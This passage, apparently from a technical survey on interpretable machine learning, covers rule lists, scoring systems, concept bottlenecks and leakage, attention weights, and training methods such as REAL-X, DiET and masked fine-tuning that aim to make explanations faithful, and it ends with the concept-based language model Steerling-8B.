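Rudin argues that a simple explanation can't match a black box everywhere, because if it did, it could replace the black box. If the two agree on 90% of cases, a user can't tell whether a given case belongs to the other 10%. Even close agreement doesn't show that they use the same features. For example, journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to scores from COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. They concluded that COMPAS depended on race, even after allowing for age and criminal history. But COMPAS seems to be nonlinear. If its scores vary nonlinearly with age, a linear term for age leaves an error, and the fitted model can attribute part of that error to race because race is correlated with age.

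This argument is strongest against surrogates for a whole model. It doesn't rule out every post-hoc explanation, since logic-based methods can be used to prove which features guarantee a single prediction without substituting a simpler model.

Rudin also makes the practical objection that people must type more than 130 inputs into COMPAS and can make mistakes. If they get 1% of entries wrong, a form with 130 entries has a 73% chance ($1 - 0.99^{130}$) of containing at least one error, compared with 5% for a form with five entries.

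These drawbacks might be worth accepting if black boxes predicted much better. Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy must be traded for interpretability, and points out that DARPA's 2016 chart of this trade-off was not based on data. Her claim is mainly about tabular data with meaningful columns. For such data, many models often predict about equally well (a large Rashomon set), so at least one of them is probably readable. Interpreting a model can also help improve it. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on fixed data, while interpreting the results exposed faults in the data and led to larger gains.

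### Reading models of tables

Building an interpretable model can be harder than explaining a black box. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) list ten "grand challenges" in *Interpretable Machine Learning*. Four concern established designs: sparse trees and rules, scoring systems, additive models, and reasoning from earlier cases. Two concern neural networks whose parts represent separate concepts, with or without concept labels. The rest are reducing data to a few dimensions for plotting, building physical or causal constraints into models, exploring the Rashomon set, and interpretable reinforcement learning.

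A sparse tree or rule list is short enough to follow by hand. An algorithm called CORELS found one for defendants in Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. Everyone else gets the prediction "no arrest". A 30-year-old with one earlier offence meets none of the conditions, and can see that three more offences would change the result. CORELS looks for the list that minimises

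$$\text{share of training cases misclassified} + \lambda \cdot \text{number of rules}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.01$, an extra rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be worth adding. Older methods such as CART choose one split at a time and never revise a bad one, whereas GOSDT optimises the whole tree. On a small classic dataset, CART built a tree with 16 leaves that classified 69.44% of test cases correctly, while GOSDT reached 73.15% with 9 leaves.

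A scoring system adds up small whole numbers. Suppose a person gets 2 points for having more than three earlier offences and 1 point for being under 24, and the total $s$ gives a risk of $1/(1 + e^{-(s-2)})$. A 22-year-old with five offences has 3 points and a risk of 73%, and one with no offences has 1 point and a risk of 27%. Doctors have long built such systems by hand, while RiskSLIM, a newer algorithm, chooses the points from data.

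Generalized additive models replace the points with curves:

$$f(x) = b + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_M(x_M).$$

A reader looks up each feature's value on its own curve and adds the results. If a feature's effect rises steeply and then falls, as in model B earlier, the reader can see from the curve that a further increase would lower the output, which a SHAP value doesn't show. But no sum of single-feature curves equals the product $x_1 \cdot x_2$ everywhere, so an interaction needs its own term, usually a surface for a pair of features.

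Rudin's accuracy claim holds up fairly well on tabular data. The CORELS list had about the same error rates as COMPAS in Broward County. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because experts designed COMPAS without a learning algorithm, so matching it doesn't mean matching the best available predictor. Credit scoring is a better test. In 2018 FICO asked contestants to build a black box for predicting loan defaults and then explain it. An additive model won one of the prizes, and according to Rudin the interpretable models did as well as the black boxes. In Thackshanaramana's comparison, though, logistic regression was about three percentage points less accurate than the tree-based models. Logistic regression fits only straight-line effects, so a model that fits curves or a well-optimised tree might close some of that gap. Rudin and colleagues accept that very small models almost always lose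 some accuracy.

### Prototype networks

A rule about a few pixels would explain very little about a photograph. Prototype networks instead compare parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. Chen, Li and colleagues added a layer to an ordinary image network that stores typical patches for each class, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. For a new photograph, the network measures how similar its best-matching part is to each patch, and computes

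$$\text{score}_k = \sum_j w_{kj}\, s_j,$$

where $s_j$ is the similarity to patch $j$ and $w_{kj}$ is the weight of that patch for class $k$. With similarities of 0.9 for the head and 0.5 for the throat, and weights of 2 and 1, the head contributes 1.8 to the sparrow score and the throat 0.5. The user sees each patch beside the part of the photograph that matched it. Rudin, who worked on these networks, reports that they were about as accurate as the networks they started from.

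The sum is the network's real computation, but a person may misread the similarities. The network calculates them from its internal activity, and two pictures side by side don't show why it rates them as alike. Where a person sees two heads, the network may be responding to a shade of brown or a blurred background. Rudin's caption for the sparrow describes only what each prototype "seems" to compare.

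To find out what the match depends on, a researcher can recolour the head without changing its shape and measure the similarity again. If the similarity falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the match depended mostly on colour, and the explanation should include that.

### A concept bottleneck, step by step

A concept bottleneck makes a network pass its prediction through named variables. Suppose a network looks at a photograph of a bird and gives a score of 0.2 for "webbed feet", 0.6 for "hooked beak" and 0.9 for "white head". A final layer then multiplies these scores by fixed weights and adds them up:

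$$\text{gull} = 3(0.2) + 0(0.6) + 1(0.9) = 1.5, \qquad \text{eagle} = 0(0.2) + 2(0.6) + 1(0.9) = 2.1.$$

The prediction is "eagle". The white head adds 0.9 to both classes, so the eagle score is higher because of the beak. A user can correct the model's inputs, which a heat map does not allow. A birdwatcher notices that the feet, half hidden by water, are webbed, and changes the value for webbed feet from 0.2 to 1. The gull score rises to $3 + 0.9 = 3.9$, the eagle score stays at 2.1, and the prediction becomes "gull".

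An ordinary concept bottleneck model can choose only among the classes it has learned. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) removed this limit using CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture fits a text. It added one concept layer for pictures and another for texts. The resulting model scores a class by multiplying the two sets of concept scores and adding the largest products, usually the top five. A user can type in a new class name and see which concepts link it to the picture.

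The table compares this model with CLIP on four of the seven image datasets tested. The "trained" columns give accuracy in per cent after training on the dataset, and the "new" columns give accuracy without that training.

| Dataset | CLIP, trained | Bottleneck, trained | CLIP, new | Bottleneck, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (simple objects) | 98.0 | 97.5 | 96.2 | 95.3 |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 83.9 | 81.9 | 75.3 | 66.1 |
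| DTD (textures) | 82.1 | 75.6 | 55.3 | 50.2 |
| CUB (bird species) | 84.5 | 75.0 | 62.3 | 36.3 |

The average loss over all seven datasets was 3.9 points with training and 9.8 without. Rudin and colleagues wrote in 2021 that interpretable networks need not lose accuracy even on the hardest image benchmarks. This recent design loses accuracy wherever the concept list misses details that distinguish the classes, but another design might do better, so these results don't refute their claim.

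The claim that interpretable networks keep their accuracy has the least support for text. Rudin and colleagues group text with images and sound as "raw" data, but the networks they cite as proof are image models. Shi and colleagues provide some indirect evidence from the Flickr30k collection of captioned photographs. CLIP ranked the right caption for a photograph first 85.3% of the time, and the bottleneck did so 71.7% of the time. The gap was much smaller for finding the right photograph for a caption (64.9% against 61.8%). Neither task involves classifying or writing long texts, where the meaning of a word depends on many others.

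Shi and colleagues also tested corrections on a large scale. Raising the scores of concepts labelled as present increased accuracy on the bird photographs from 76.5% to 83.2%. When they shuffled the labels among the concepts, accuracy fell to 53.5%, so the gain depended on which concepts they raised. But they made the training labels by having an object detector search each picture only for concepts associated with its true class. If they labelled the test pictures in the same way, the corrections contained information about the correct species, and corrections by a person who didn't know the species would raise accuracy less.

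The researchers then showed people 100 ImageNet pictures, each with the correct label and the top five concepts from the model and from SpLiCE, an earlier method, and asked which explanation was better. Participants found the trained version's explanations more relevant than SpLiCE's in 64.5% of cases and more informative in 66.6%. This measures plausibility, because participants didn't have to use the explanations for a task. To measure usefulness, the researchers could have hidden the correct label and tested whether the concepts helped people notice the model's mistakes.

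### Leakage

A concept variable can be accurate and still carry information that its name doesn't describe. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) uses a toy task with two concepts, $c_1$ and $c_2$, where the label $y$ is 1 if at least one of them is present. Suppose a network gives $c_1$ a score of 0.9 when $c_1$ is present, 0.4 when only $c_2$ is present, and 0.1 when neither is. With a cut-off at 0.5, every prediction of $c_1$ is correct. But when $c_1$ is absent, the score also shows whether $c_2$ is present, and therefore what the label is.

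Mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, makes leakage measurable. The score $\hat c_1$ leaks information about the label if

$$I(\hat c_1; y) > I(c_1; y).$$

If each concept is present half the time, independently of the other, the true $c_1$ carries 0.31 bits about $y$. The score carries 0.81 bits, which is enough to determine $y$ completely. When Parisini and colleagues trained networks on this task with little weight on concept accuracy, the scores for $c_1$ followed the label more closely than they followed the concept.

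Leakage matters most when someone tries to correct a concept. Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts covers, so training may encode signs of spread in the score for grade. A doctor who corrects the grade then changes that information too. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives another example, in which a model encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" to help it predict "male".

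In a wide bottleneck the names may mean nothing at all. If $\phi(x)$ is the list of features a network extracts from a picture and $W$ is its original final layer, the class scores are $W\phi(x)$. Now insert a concept layer $W_C$ with random weights and as many concepts as features. Such a matrix almost certainly has an inverse, so a new final layer $W_F = W W_C^{-1}$ gives

$$W_F W_C\, \phi(x) = W \phi(x),$$

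which is exactly the original prediction. High accuracy is therefore no evidence that the concepts are real. Shi and colleagues respond by limiting how many concepts count and by replacing the fitted final layer with concept scores for the class name. Their concept layers still learn partly from the class labels, so some leakage remains possible.

The strictest remedy for the leak is to round each concept to 0 or 1 and train the final layer only on true concept values. In the toy task, 0.4 and 0.1 both round to 0, so the leak disappears. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes rounding as an improvised form of a more general remedy, which is to compress each variable until it contains only information about its concept.

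*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that removing leakage makes models too inaccurate when the list of concepts is incomplete, as it usually is. On the bird photographs with only 22 concepts, a bottleneck without leakage classified 47.6% correctly, while a hybrid with 500 additional unnamed variables reached 73.3%. To keep the hybrid correctable, training repeatedly replaced its concept scores with the true values and penalised the model if it then predicted the wrong class. Correcting concepts then improved the hybrid's predictions, and on average 4.3 of the five largest weights for a species matched those of the leak-free model, compared with 2.0 without this training.

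Espinosa Zarlenga calls such leakage "benign" and considers a partial explanation better than a much less accurate model. That may be right for someone who mainly wants to correct mistakes. But the five largest weights reveal little about the combined effect of 500 smaller ones, and the extra 26 points of accuracy come from information that no concept describes. Concept values fully determine the leak-free model's prediction but only partly determine the hybrid's, so the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability returns whenever the concept list is incomplete.

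Leakage scores also need careful interpretation. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) computed them for four designs, and one of them, ECBM, scored almost zero. ECBM predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts, so there is little reason for its concepts to carry extra information, but they also don't explain the prediction.

### Attention weights

One reason to doubt attention weights as a built-in explanation is that a transformer mixes information from different tokens (words or parts of words). Each layer computes a new vector for every token from the vectors in the layer below, and the attention weights are the proportions of the mix. A weight of 0.9 on "good" in the last layer doesn't show that the word "good" decided the prediction, because the vector at that position may already contain information from other tokens.

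But above the bottom layer, the vector at the position of "good" no longer represents only that word. Take the text "not good" and two layers. In the lower layer, the vector for "good" becomes a mix of 0.6 "not" and 0.4 "good", while the vector for "not" stays the same. The upper layer then puts a weight of 0.9 on the position of "good" and 0.1 on that of "not". The original words contribute

$$\text{good}: 0.9 \cdot 0.4 = 0.36, \qquad \text{not}: 0.9 \cdot 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.64.$$

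So most of the final mix comes from "not", although the upper layer gives "good" the most weight. Espinosa Zarlenga cites three papers from 2019 as strong evidence that attention weights do not, in general, reflect how a model reaches its decisions.

Attention rollout multiplies the weights through the layers, as in this calculation. It corrects for the mixing, but it still measures only how much of a vector enters the mix, not how the vector affects the output. A word can have a large share and no effect if later layers don't use what it contributed. The nearly flat rollout maps in the 2026 benchmark also suggest that rollout reveals little after many layers of mixing. Replacing "not" with another word and running the model again tests the effect of "not" directly.

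### Testing the claim that a model explains itself

Researchers have mostly relied on intuition to decide which models count as inherently explainable. Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, propose a test. The model's maker divides the model into parts, states what each part does, and gives evidence that a particular audience can accept, such as a derivation or an experiment. The maker must also state how the parts combine and give the same kind of evidence. The model passes if these statements cover every part and every combination. On this view, an attention weight or a SHAP value can be evidence for a statement about the model, but it isn't an explanation by itself.

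A regression with five variables is easy to interpret because a person can understand five effects adding up. With 10,000 variables, each coefficient is still clear, but saying that they all add up explains little unless the variables fall into meaningful groups. With a dense neural network, the explanation fails before the parts can be combined, because nothing marks out what the parts are. Even a network with 4 inputs, two layers of 16 neurons and 1 output has 336 connections, and so $2^{336}$ possible sets of connections to consider.

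Merry and colleagues applied the test to PREDICT, a model of heart disease risk that about a third of New Zealand's primary care practices use. They explained its 12 predictors one by one, then combined them in four groups, then in a single formula. They state that each extra year of age raises the risk by about 7–8%. PREDICT also contains interactions of age with diabetes and with blood pressure, so this figure applies only to someone without diabetes and with average blood pressure, and the explanation of how the parts combine has to include that.

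The test is sufficient but not necessary, so failing it doesn't prove that a model is unexplainable. Merry and colleagues also leave open whether an explanation that passes is useful. They checked the PREDICT explanation themselves, left further checking to readers, and ran no experiment with doctors. Still, the test would detect a leaky bottleneck, because it requires evidence for a statement such as "this variable measures tumour grade", and finding that the variable also predicts whether the cancer has spread would contradict that statement.

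Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, ask for something that a deep network can satisfy more easily. They call an explanation aligned if the model computes its prediction from the explanation in one simple step. Their PiNets do this with

$$\hat y = a + \sum_d \pi_d(x)\, z_d,$$

where $z_d$ are features a person can understand, such as pixels, and a neural network chooses the coefficients $\pi_d(x)$ anew for each input. The coefficients are the explanation, and the prediction follows from them by addition.

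Alignment does not determine how much each feature contributes. For example, a PiNet could compute the product $x_1 \cdot x_2$ with the coefficients $(x_2, 0)$, $(0, x_1)$ or $(x_2/2, x_1/2)$. At the input $(2, 1)$, the features then contribute $(2, 0)$, $(0, 2)$ or $(1, 1)$. All three are perfectly aligned and add up to 2, but they divide that total differently between the features. The formula also doesn't show how the network computed its coefficients.

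Lobet and Chiaromonte trained PiNets to detect whether a picture contained a triangle. Versions with a poorly designed decoder, the part that produces the coefficients, were highly accurate, but their maps didn't mark the triangles. A better decoder and changes to the training made the maps about as good as Grad-CAM's. Adding just 25 maps of the triangles' true positions to the training data made them nearly perfect.

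A PiNet learned to map floods in satellite images from only three totals per image: the numbers of water, non-water and unusable pixels (because of clouds, for example). It found 80% of the flooded pixels, compared with 90% for a network trained on pixel-by-pixel maps. It estimated the flooded area better, with an average error of 1,110 pixels compared with 2,582, probably because it was trained on that quantity. PiNets have so far been tested only on images, where a person can see whether a map marks the right place.

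## Experiments that train ordinary models to make their explanations faithful

Prototype networks, concept bottlenecks and PiNets get their explanations from special architectures. In *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024), Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues suggested keeping an ordinary architecture and changing how the model is trained, so that an explanation of it is more likely to be right, or at least easy to check.

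They think that interpretable model design and post-hoc explanation have both failed. Most companies lack the staff to design an interpretable network for each task, so they start from a general-purpose pretrained model. The interpretable designs are also often interpretable only in part. A neural module network, for example, answers a question by running a readable program such as "find the numbers, filter them, take the largest", but each step is a black-box network that may not perform the operation it is named after. As for post-hoc explanation, they object that researchers keep proposing methods that others then show to be unfaithful, and that without guarantees nobody could tell when a faithful one had arrived. This criticism goes too far for logic-based explanations, which come with a proof, but it fits attribution scores well.

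The paper describes three approaches to getting faithful explanations. The first trains a model so that a particular kind of explanation becomes faithful to it, which assumes that the measure of faithfulness used in training is close enough to actual faithfulness. The second trains a model so that anyone can measure an explanation's faithfulness with little computation, then searches for the explanation that scores best, which assumes that the search is computationally feasible. Both also assume that the changed training doesn't reduce accuracy. The third trains a model to state its own reasons, which assumes that it can learn to describe its reasoning accurately. The tests of self-explanations described earlier give little support for that assumption so far.

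### Training an explainer and a predictor together

Early work on the first route trained two networks at once. A selector sees the whole input and picks a few features, and a predictor has to give the answer from those features alone. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log q(y \mid x_s) - \lambda |s|\big],$$

where $s$ is the set of selected features, $x_s$ is the input with everything else masked, $q$ is the probability that the predictor gives to the correct label $y$, and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each selected feature. Once trained, the selector explains a new input in a single pass, while LIME and SHAP need many queries. And if the predictor is accurate, the selected features seem to be the ones that matter.

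Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, showed that a predictor can classify accurately from selected features even when those features don't explain the label. They trained L2X, which learns a selector and a predictor together, on handwritten digits and let it select one pixel per image. The predictor still classified 96.0% of the digits correctly. One pixel's value can't distinguish ten digits, so the information can come from its position. The selector could classify the image itself, then mark the top left pixel for every 0, the pixel beside it for every 1, and so on, and the predictor would learn to infer the digit from the position. Jethani and colleagues proved that if the input fully determines the label, and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution under this objective never selects more than one feature, so better optimisation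 makes the explanation worse.

Joint training can also leave a feature out of the explanation even though it determines which other features matter. For example, if a patient with chest pain has an abnormal level of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, the doctor looks at a heart scan; if the level is normal, a chest X-ray may be more informative. The selector can use the troponin value to choose either the scan or the X-ray and pass only that to the predictor. Which one the predictor receives indicates whether troponin was abnormal, so troponin never appears in the explanation, although it affected every prediction. In three artificial datasets with such a feature, L2X selected it for only 24–62% of the inputs.

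ROAR would not expose the code, because a network retrained on the selected pixels can learn the code too. Jethani and colleagues instead trained an evaluator on images in which they masked each pixel with probability ½, so the positions of the visible pixels carried no information about the label. When the evaluator saw only the one pixel L2X selected from each image, it classified 11.4% of images correctly, about chance.

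Their repair, REAL-X, trains the predictor in the same way, only on random masks and never on the selector's choices, so the two networks cannot develop a code. REAL-X classified 93.8% of the digits correctly, and the evaluator got 86.7% right from the same pixels. For INVASE, another jointly trained method, the figures were 93.1% and 50.3%. REAL-X also selected the deciding feature for every input in the artificial datasets. Two radiologists ranked the selections of four methods on 50 chest X-rays by whether they showed enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the next best method had 2.29.

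The comparison somewhat favours REAL-X, because its predictor and the evaluator have the same training objective, and the radiologists judged plausibility. Separate training also allows one-sided selection. Suppose a film review praises the acting and criticises the plot. The selector can use the whole review to classify it as positive, then select only the praise. The predictor and the evaluator will both classify the review as positive, but the explanation omits the criticism.

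### Training a model to ignore what its explanation leaves out

*Discriminative Feature Attributions* (Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2023) replaced the selector network with an optimisation procedure, so there is no second network to learn a code. Its method, Distractor Erasure Tuning (DiET), starts from a trained classifier. Suppose the classifier gives a photograph a 0.95 probability of showing a camel, and painting the sky grey lowers this to 0.60 because no training photograph had a grey block at the top. An explanation based on erasure will then mark the sky as important. DiET retrains the classifier until painting the sky grey barely changes the probability.

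Nobody tells the procedure which pixels are sky, so it has to find the mask and adjust the model together. Apart from how the weights are written, it minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert m \rVert_1 + \lambda \lVert f(x) - f(\tilde x)\rVert_1 + \mu \lVert f_0(x) - f(x)\rVert_1\big], \qquad \tilde x = m \odot x + (1 - m) \odot q.$$

Each image $x$ has its own mask $m$, which is 1 for pixels to keep and 0 for pixels to replace, and $\odot$ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The replacement $q$ is a uniform colour close to the dataset average. $f_0$ is the original model and $f$ is the tuned copy. The first term favours small masks, the second keeps the output the same when the other pixels are replaced, and the third keeps the copy close to the original. The procedure shrinks the masks with $f$ fixed, rounds them to zeros and ones, and then trains $f$ with the masks fixed. It repeats these steps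 with smaller and smaller masks.

One test used a pneumonia dataset with a faint patch of noise added to every healthy chest X-ray. Moving the patch to the pneumonia images cut the classifier's accuracy from 100% to 0%, which confirmed that it relied on the patch. Each explanation's score was its overlap with the true patch, where 1 is a perfect match. DiET scored 0.82, FullGrad, the best of the gradient-based methods in the comparison, scored 0.53, and Grad-CAM scored zero. On digits placed among distracting shapes, DiET's advantage was smaller, 0.46 against 0.39. Across three datasets, the tuned models gave the same label as the originals for at least 99.5% of images, and for at least 97.5% when they were given only the selected pixels.

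Bhalla and colleagues also proved that masks of this kind recover exactly the pixels that carry information about the label, provided that the model predicts as well as the data allow, the model is robust to the chosen replacement, and the information is not redundant. Photographs often violate the last condition. For example, a camel's head and its hump may each be enough to identify it.

The explanation describes the tuned copy, which is only a surrogate for the original classifier and may use different pixels even where the two models' labels agree. A hospital would have to deploy the tuned copy to get an explanation of the model it uses.

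### Making the erasure test valid

Removing "superb" from the film review lowered the prediction partly because it broke the sentence. In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) removed this problem by training the model on texts with missing words. They used RoBERTa, a language model pretrained to fill in hidden words. Pretraining usually hides at most about 15% of the words, and such models may lose their ability to handle gaps when they are fine-tuned for a task. "Masked fine-tuning" leaves half of each training batch intact and, in each text in the other half, hides a randomly chosen share of the words, between 0% and 100%.

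The researchers trained two sizes of RoBERTa on 16 classification datasets, with five random seeds each. Masked fine-tuning did not lower accuracy on intact texts, although it took roughly twice as many passes through the data. On two synthetic reasoning tasks, the larger model was sometimes unstable, in up to three of the five runs. With every word hidden, models with ordinary fine-tuning did worse than always guessing the most common class, while those with masked fine-tuning did about as well as that guess. The researchers also used a statistical test to compare each model's internal activity on the masked test texts with its activity on randomly masked validation texts. Only the models with masked fine-tuning passed consistently, with a few exceptions when every word was hidden. Passing means the test found no sign of unfamiliar inputs, but it doesn't prove there were none.

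An erasure test can now be run on the model that will be used, without the retraining that ROAR needs. The test hides the highest-scoring words, for instance the top 10%, recomputes the scores, hides the next 10%, and continues until no words are left. Recomputing matters when two words carry the same information, because the second becomes important only after the first is hidden. The faithfulness score is the average gap, in percentage points, between the resulting accuracy and the accuracy after hiding random words.

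| Explanation | Film reviews (SST2) | Synthetic reasoning (bAbI-2) |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| Input times gradient, signed | −3.7 | 19.7 |
| Integrated Gradients, signed | 31.8 | 40.3 |
| Hiding one word at a time, signed | 51.6 | 40.2 |
| Beam search | 56.4 | 41.1 |

A negative score means that the explanation did worse than a random ranking. Signed scores have an advantage here because they can identify the words that support the right answer, and hiding only those words pushes the model towards the wrong one. Beam search looks for the order of hiding words that gives the best faithfulness score, keeping several promising partial orders at each step. Because it optimizes that score directly, its high score is not independent evidence that the explanation is good. The result does show that the search is practical to compute, as the second route requires.

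Even a perfect search would identify only the words that lower accuracy most when hidden from the model. Replacing "superb" with "long" may have a different effect from hiding it, because the model then reads a different review rather than one with a word visibly missing. The researchers also couldn't test whether masked fine-tuning had made explanations more faithful, because the erasure test isn't valid on the ordinary model. Their method doesn't directly apply to models that write text one word at a time, although *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* cites a similar approach that used GPT-2.

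### Turning a trained network into a concept bottleneck

Other researchers keep a trained network and replace only its last layer. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, learned a concept vector $c_i$ for each concept, as in TCAV, from 50 pairs of images with and without it. The images can come from a different dataset. If $h(x)$ is the network's activity on image $x$, the concept score is

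$$\frac{h(x) \cdot c_i}{\lVert c_i \rVert^2},$$

and a new linear layer with few nonzero weights predicts the class from these scores.

A bottleneck with only eight concepts, such as "blue-whitish veil", classified skin lesions almost as well as the original network (0.947 against 0.963, where 1 means that the model ranks every malignant lesion above every benign one). On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, a bottleneck with 170 general concepts reduced accuracy from 70.1% to 52.0%. Adding a second linear layer that uses the network's whole activity raised it to 68.0%. However, the concept weights then explain only part of each prediction, because the second layer's contribution isn't tied to named concepts.

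A bottleneck of this kind also helped people repair models. Thirty machine learning practitioners and researchers examined nine classifiers whose training data contained a misleading cue; for instance, every training picture of a keyboard also showed a cat. They looked at the ten concepts with the largest weights for the affected class and removed those that made no sense, which took an average of 34 seconds per classifier. Accuracy on new pictures without the cue rose from 62.0% to 71.9%, whereas removing the same number of concepts at random lowered it to 60.4%. The explanations were therefore useful, at least to specialists, but the study didn't compare them with other kinds of explanation.

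A list of concepts drawn up in advance may omit some that the network relies on. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) therefore takes the concepts from the network itself. The method, developed at MIT and the Polytechnic University of Milan, trains a sparse autoencoder on the network's activity. GPT-4.1 names each feature after seeing ten images that activate it and ten that don't. Because each name is only a hypothesis, the researchers trained new concept detectors for the bottleneck instead of using the autoencoder's features. To create the training labels, GPT-4.1 marked each concept as present or absent in up to about 1,000 images. The researchers then trained a sparse linear layer on top of the detectors.

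To compare methods fairly, the researchers counted the concepts needed to cover 95% of the total contribution to a class score, and set the average number to five. Individual predictions can use more, although MIT News' *Improving AI models’ ability to explain their predictions* describes this as a limit of five concepts per prediction. The table gives percentage accuracy at this setting.

| Dataset | Original network | Best earlier bottleneck tested | New method |
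|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (bird species) | 76.7 | 69.1 | 73.7 |
| ISIC2018 (skin lesions) | 79.4 | 64.6 | 72.8 |
| ImageNet | 76.2 | 62.2 | 72.2 |

Naming and labelling cost about $0.16 per concept, or some $420 for the 2,648 concepts on ImageNet.

The researchers repeated the bird experiment with random words in place of the concepts. With three to five concepts per class score, the real concepts did better than the random words. With ten or more, random words did about as well, which means that much of the accuracy there came from leakage. The researchers also tested an earlier method that looks for a concept only in pictures of the classes associated with it, much as Shi and colleagues did when labelling their training images. With this method, random words matched the original network with only one or two concepts per class score, because a concept marked only in pictures of one species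 is nearly the same as the species label.

The contributions in the final layer add up exactly to the new model's class score. For one misclassified skin lesion, setting the concept "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests" to zero corrected the diagnosis. But the new model is less accurate than the original network and may reach its answers differently, so the sum doesn't explain the original. The concepts taken from a network can also be incomplete or irrelevant to the task. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory describes a variant that discards autoencoder features with low scores for interpretability and steerability, then adds concepts the user specifies.

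### Unfamiliar inputs

Each method provides a different guarantee.

| Method | Question it addresses | What the design secures | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | Which few features are enough to predict the label? | The predictor can't learn a code from the selector's choices | Whether the selection is one-sided |
| DiET | Which pixels can change colour without changing the output? | A small mask and a stable output on the training images | Other replacements, and the original model's reasons |
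| Masked fine-tuning | Which words lower accuracy most when hidden? | Gaps are familiar to the model | Whether the search finds the best explanation |
| Post-hoc concept bottleneck | How much does each concept score add to the class score? | An exact sum, if there is no unnamed part | What the concept scores measure |

Apart from the exact sum, these properties are learned in training, so they may fail on inputs unlike the training data. REAL-X's selector is itself a network and may choose badly on an X-ray from an unfamiliar machine. DiET's classifier has learned to ignore a repainted background only in pictures like those it was tuned on. Masked fine-tuning trains a film-review classifier on reviews with gaps, not on legal contracts, so a drop in its prediction on a contract is again hard to interpret. The statistical test on internal activity could at least give a warning in this case.

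*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) measured how badly concept scores can fail. The researchers used artificial pictures of single objects, each with a known shape, colour and texture, and learned the concept vectors from abstract patterns with the same concepts. Concept predictions were 98% accurate on the patterns but 77% accurate on the objects. The bottleneck still classified every object correctly, because its final layer had learned to work with the distorted scores. When the researchers replaced that layer with the correct rule for mapping concepts to classes, classification accuracy fell to 21%.

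They also found a warning sign that requires no concept labels for the new task. One trains a classifier to tell the concept images from the task images by the network's activity. If its error rate is $\epsilon$, the distance between the two sets is about

$$2(1 - 2\epsilon),$$

which is 0 when the classifier can only guess and 1.8 when it is wrong 5% of the time. Across pairs of four image sets, this distance had a correlation of more than 0.9 with the actual loss of concept accuracy.

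Labelling the task's own images avoids the shift, but the labels can then be systematically wrong. When the researchers flipped 25% of the true concept labels at random, the mistakes largely cancelled out in training, and concept accuracy was still 98%. Mistakes that follow a pattern, such as marking "boat" wherever there is water, don't cancel out. With labels from Grounding DINO, an object detector trained on natural images, the bottleneck again classified practically every object correctly, but applying the correct rule to its concepts gave the right answer only 4% of the time, compared with 3% for guessing. De Santis and colleagues use labels from GPT-4.1, which could contain patterned mistakes too. They acknowledge that no systematic check yet exists for whether a concept detector responds to the named concept or to something that merely accompanies it.

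## Steerling-8B: a language model trained with built-in explanations

Most methods in the previous two sections were tested on classifiers or started from an already trained model. Guide Labs, an AI company, instead gave its language model, Steerling-8B, a concept layer and trained it on hidden words from the start. The model has eight billion parameters, and *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) calls it the largest concept-based model now available. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company made and tested it.

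Andreas Madsen, the first author, had earlier proposed masked fine-tuning, and Julius Adebayo, the last author, had led the sanity checks for saliency maps. Both have a commercial interest in the outcome. Adebayo signed *Interpretable Intelligence* (2024), Guide Labs' statement of its aims, as co-founder and chief executive. The company markets Clarity, a platform that runs on a version of Steerling trained to follow instructions.

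### Five conditions

Suppose Steerling gives "court" a score of 4.0 as the next word in a text. The concept "legal appeals" contributes 2.5, the concept "formal tone" contributes 1.0, and 0.5 comes from no concept. Madsen and colleagues call a model inherently interpretable if its explanations meet five conditions.

The condition called nativeness requires A and B to take part in the computation that produces the 4.0. A probe trained afterwards to detect legal appeals would fail this condition, because the model may never use what the probe detects.

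The explanation agrees with an intervention only if it predicts the effect beforehand. Suppressing A should lower the score by 2.5, to 1.5. If the score falls by 2.4, the error is 0.1, which must be within a tolerance stated in advance.

An intervention is a valid test only if the model encountered similar conditions during training. Switching A off is a fair test if A was often inactive in training, but setting A to ten times its highest training value is not.

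Interpretation requires a variable's human description to match what the variable represents, so the variable named "legal appeals" has to represent legal appeals. Coverage requires the explained variables to account for at least a stated share of the prediction, and the remainder to be reported. In this example, the explained variables account for 3.5 of 4.0, or 87.5%.

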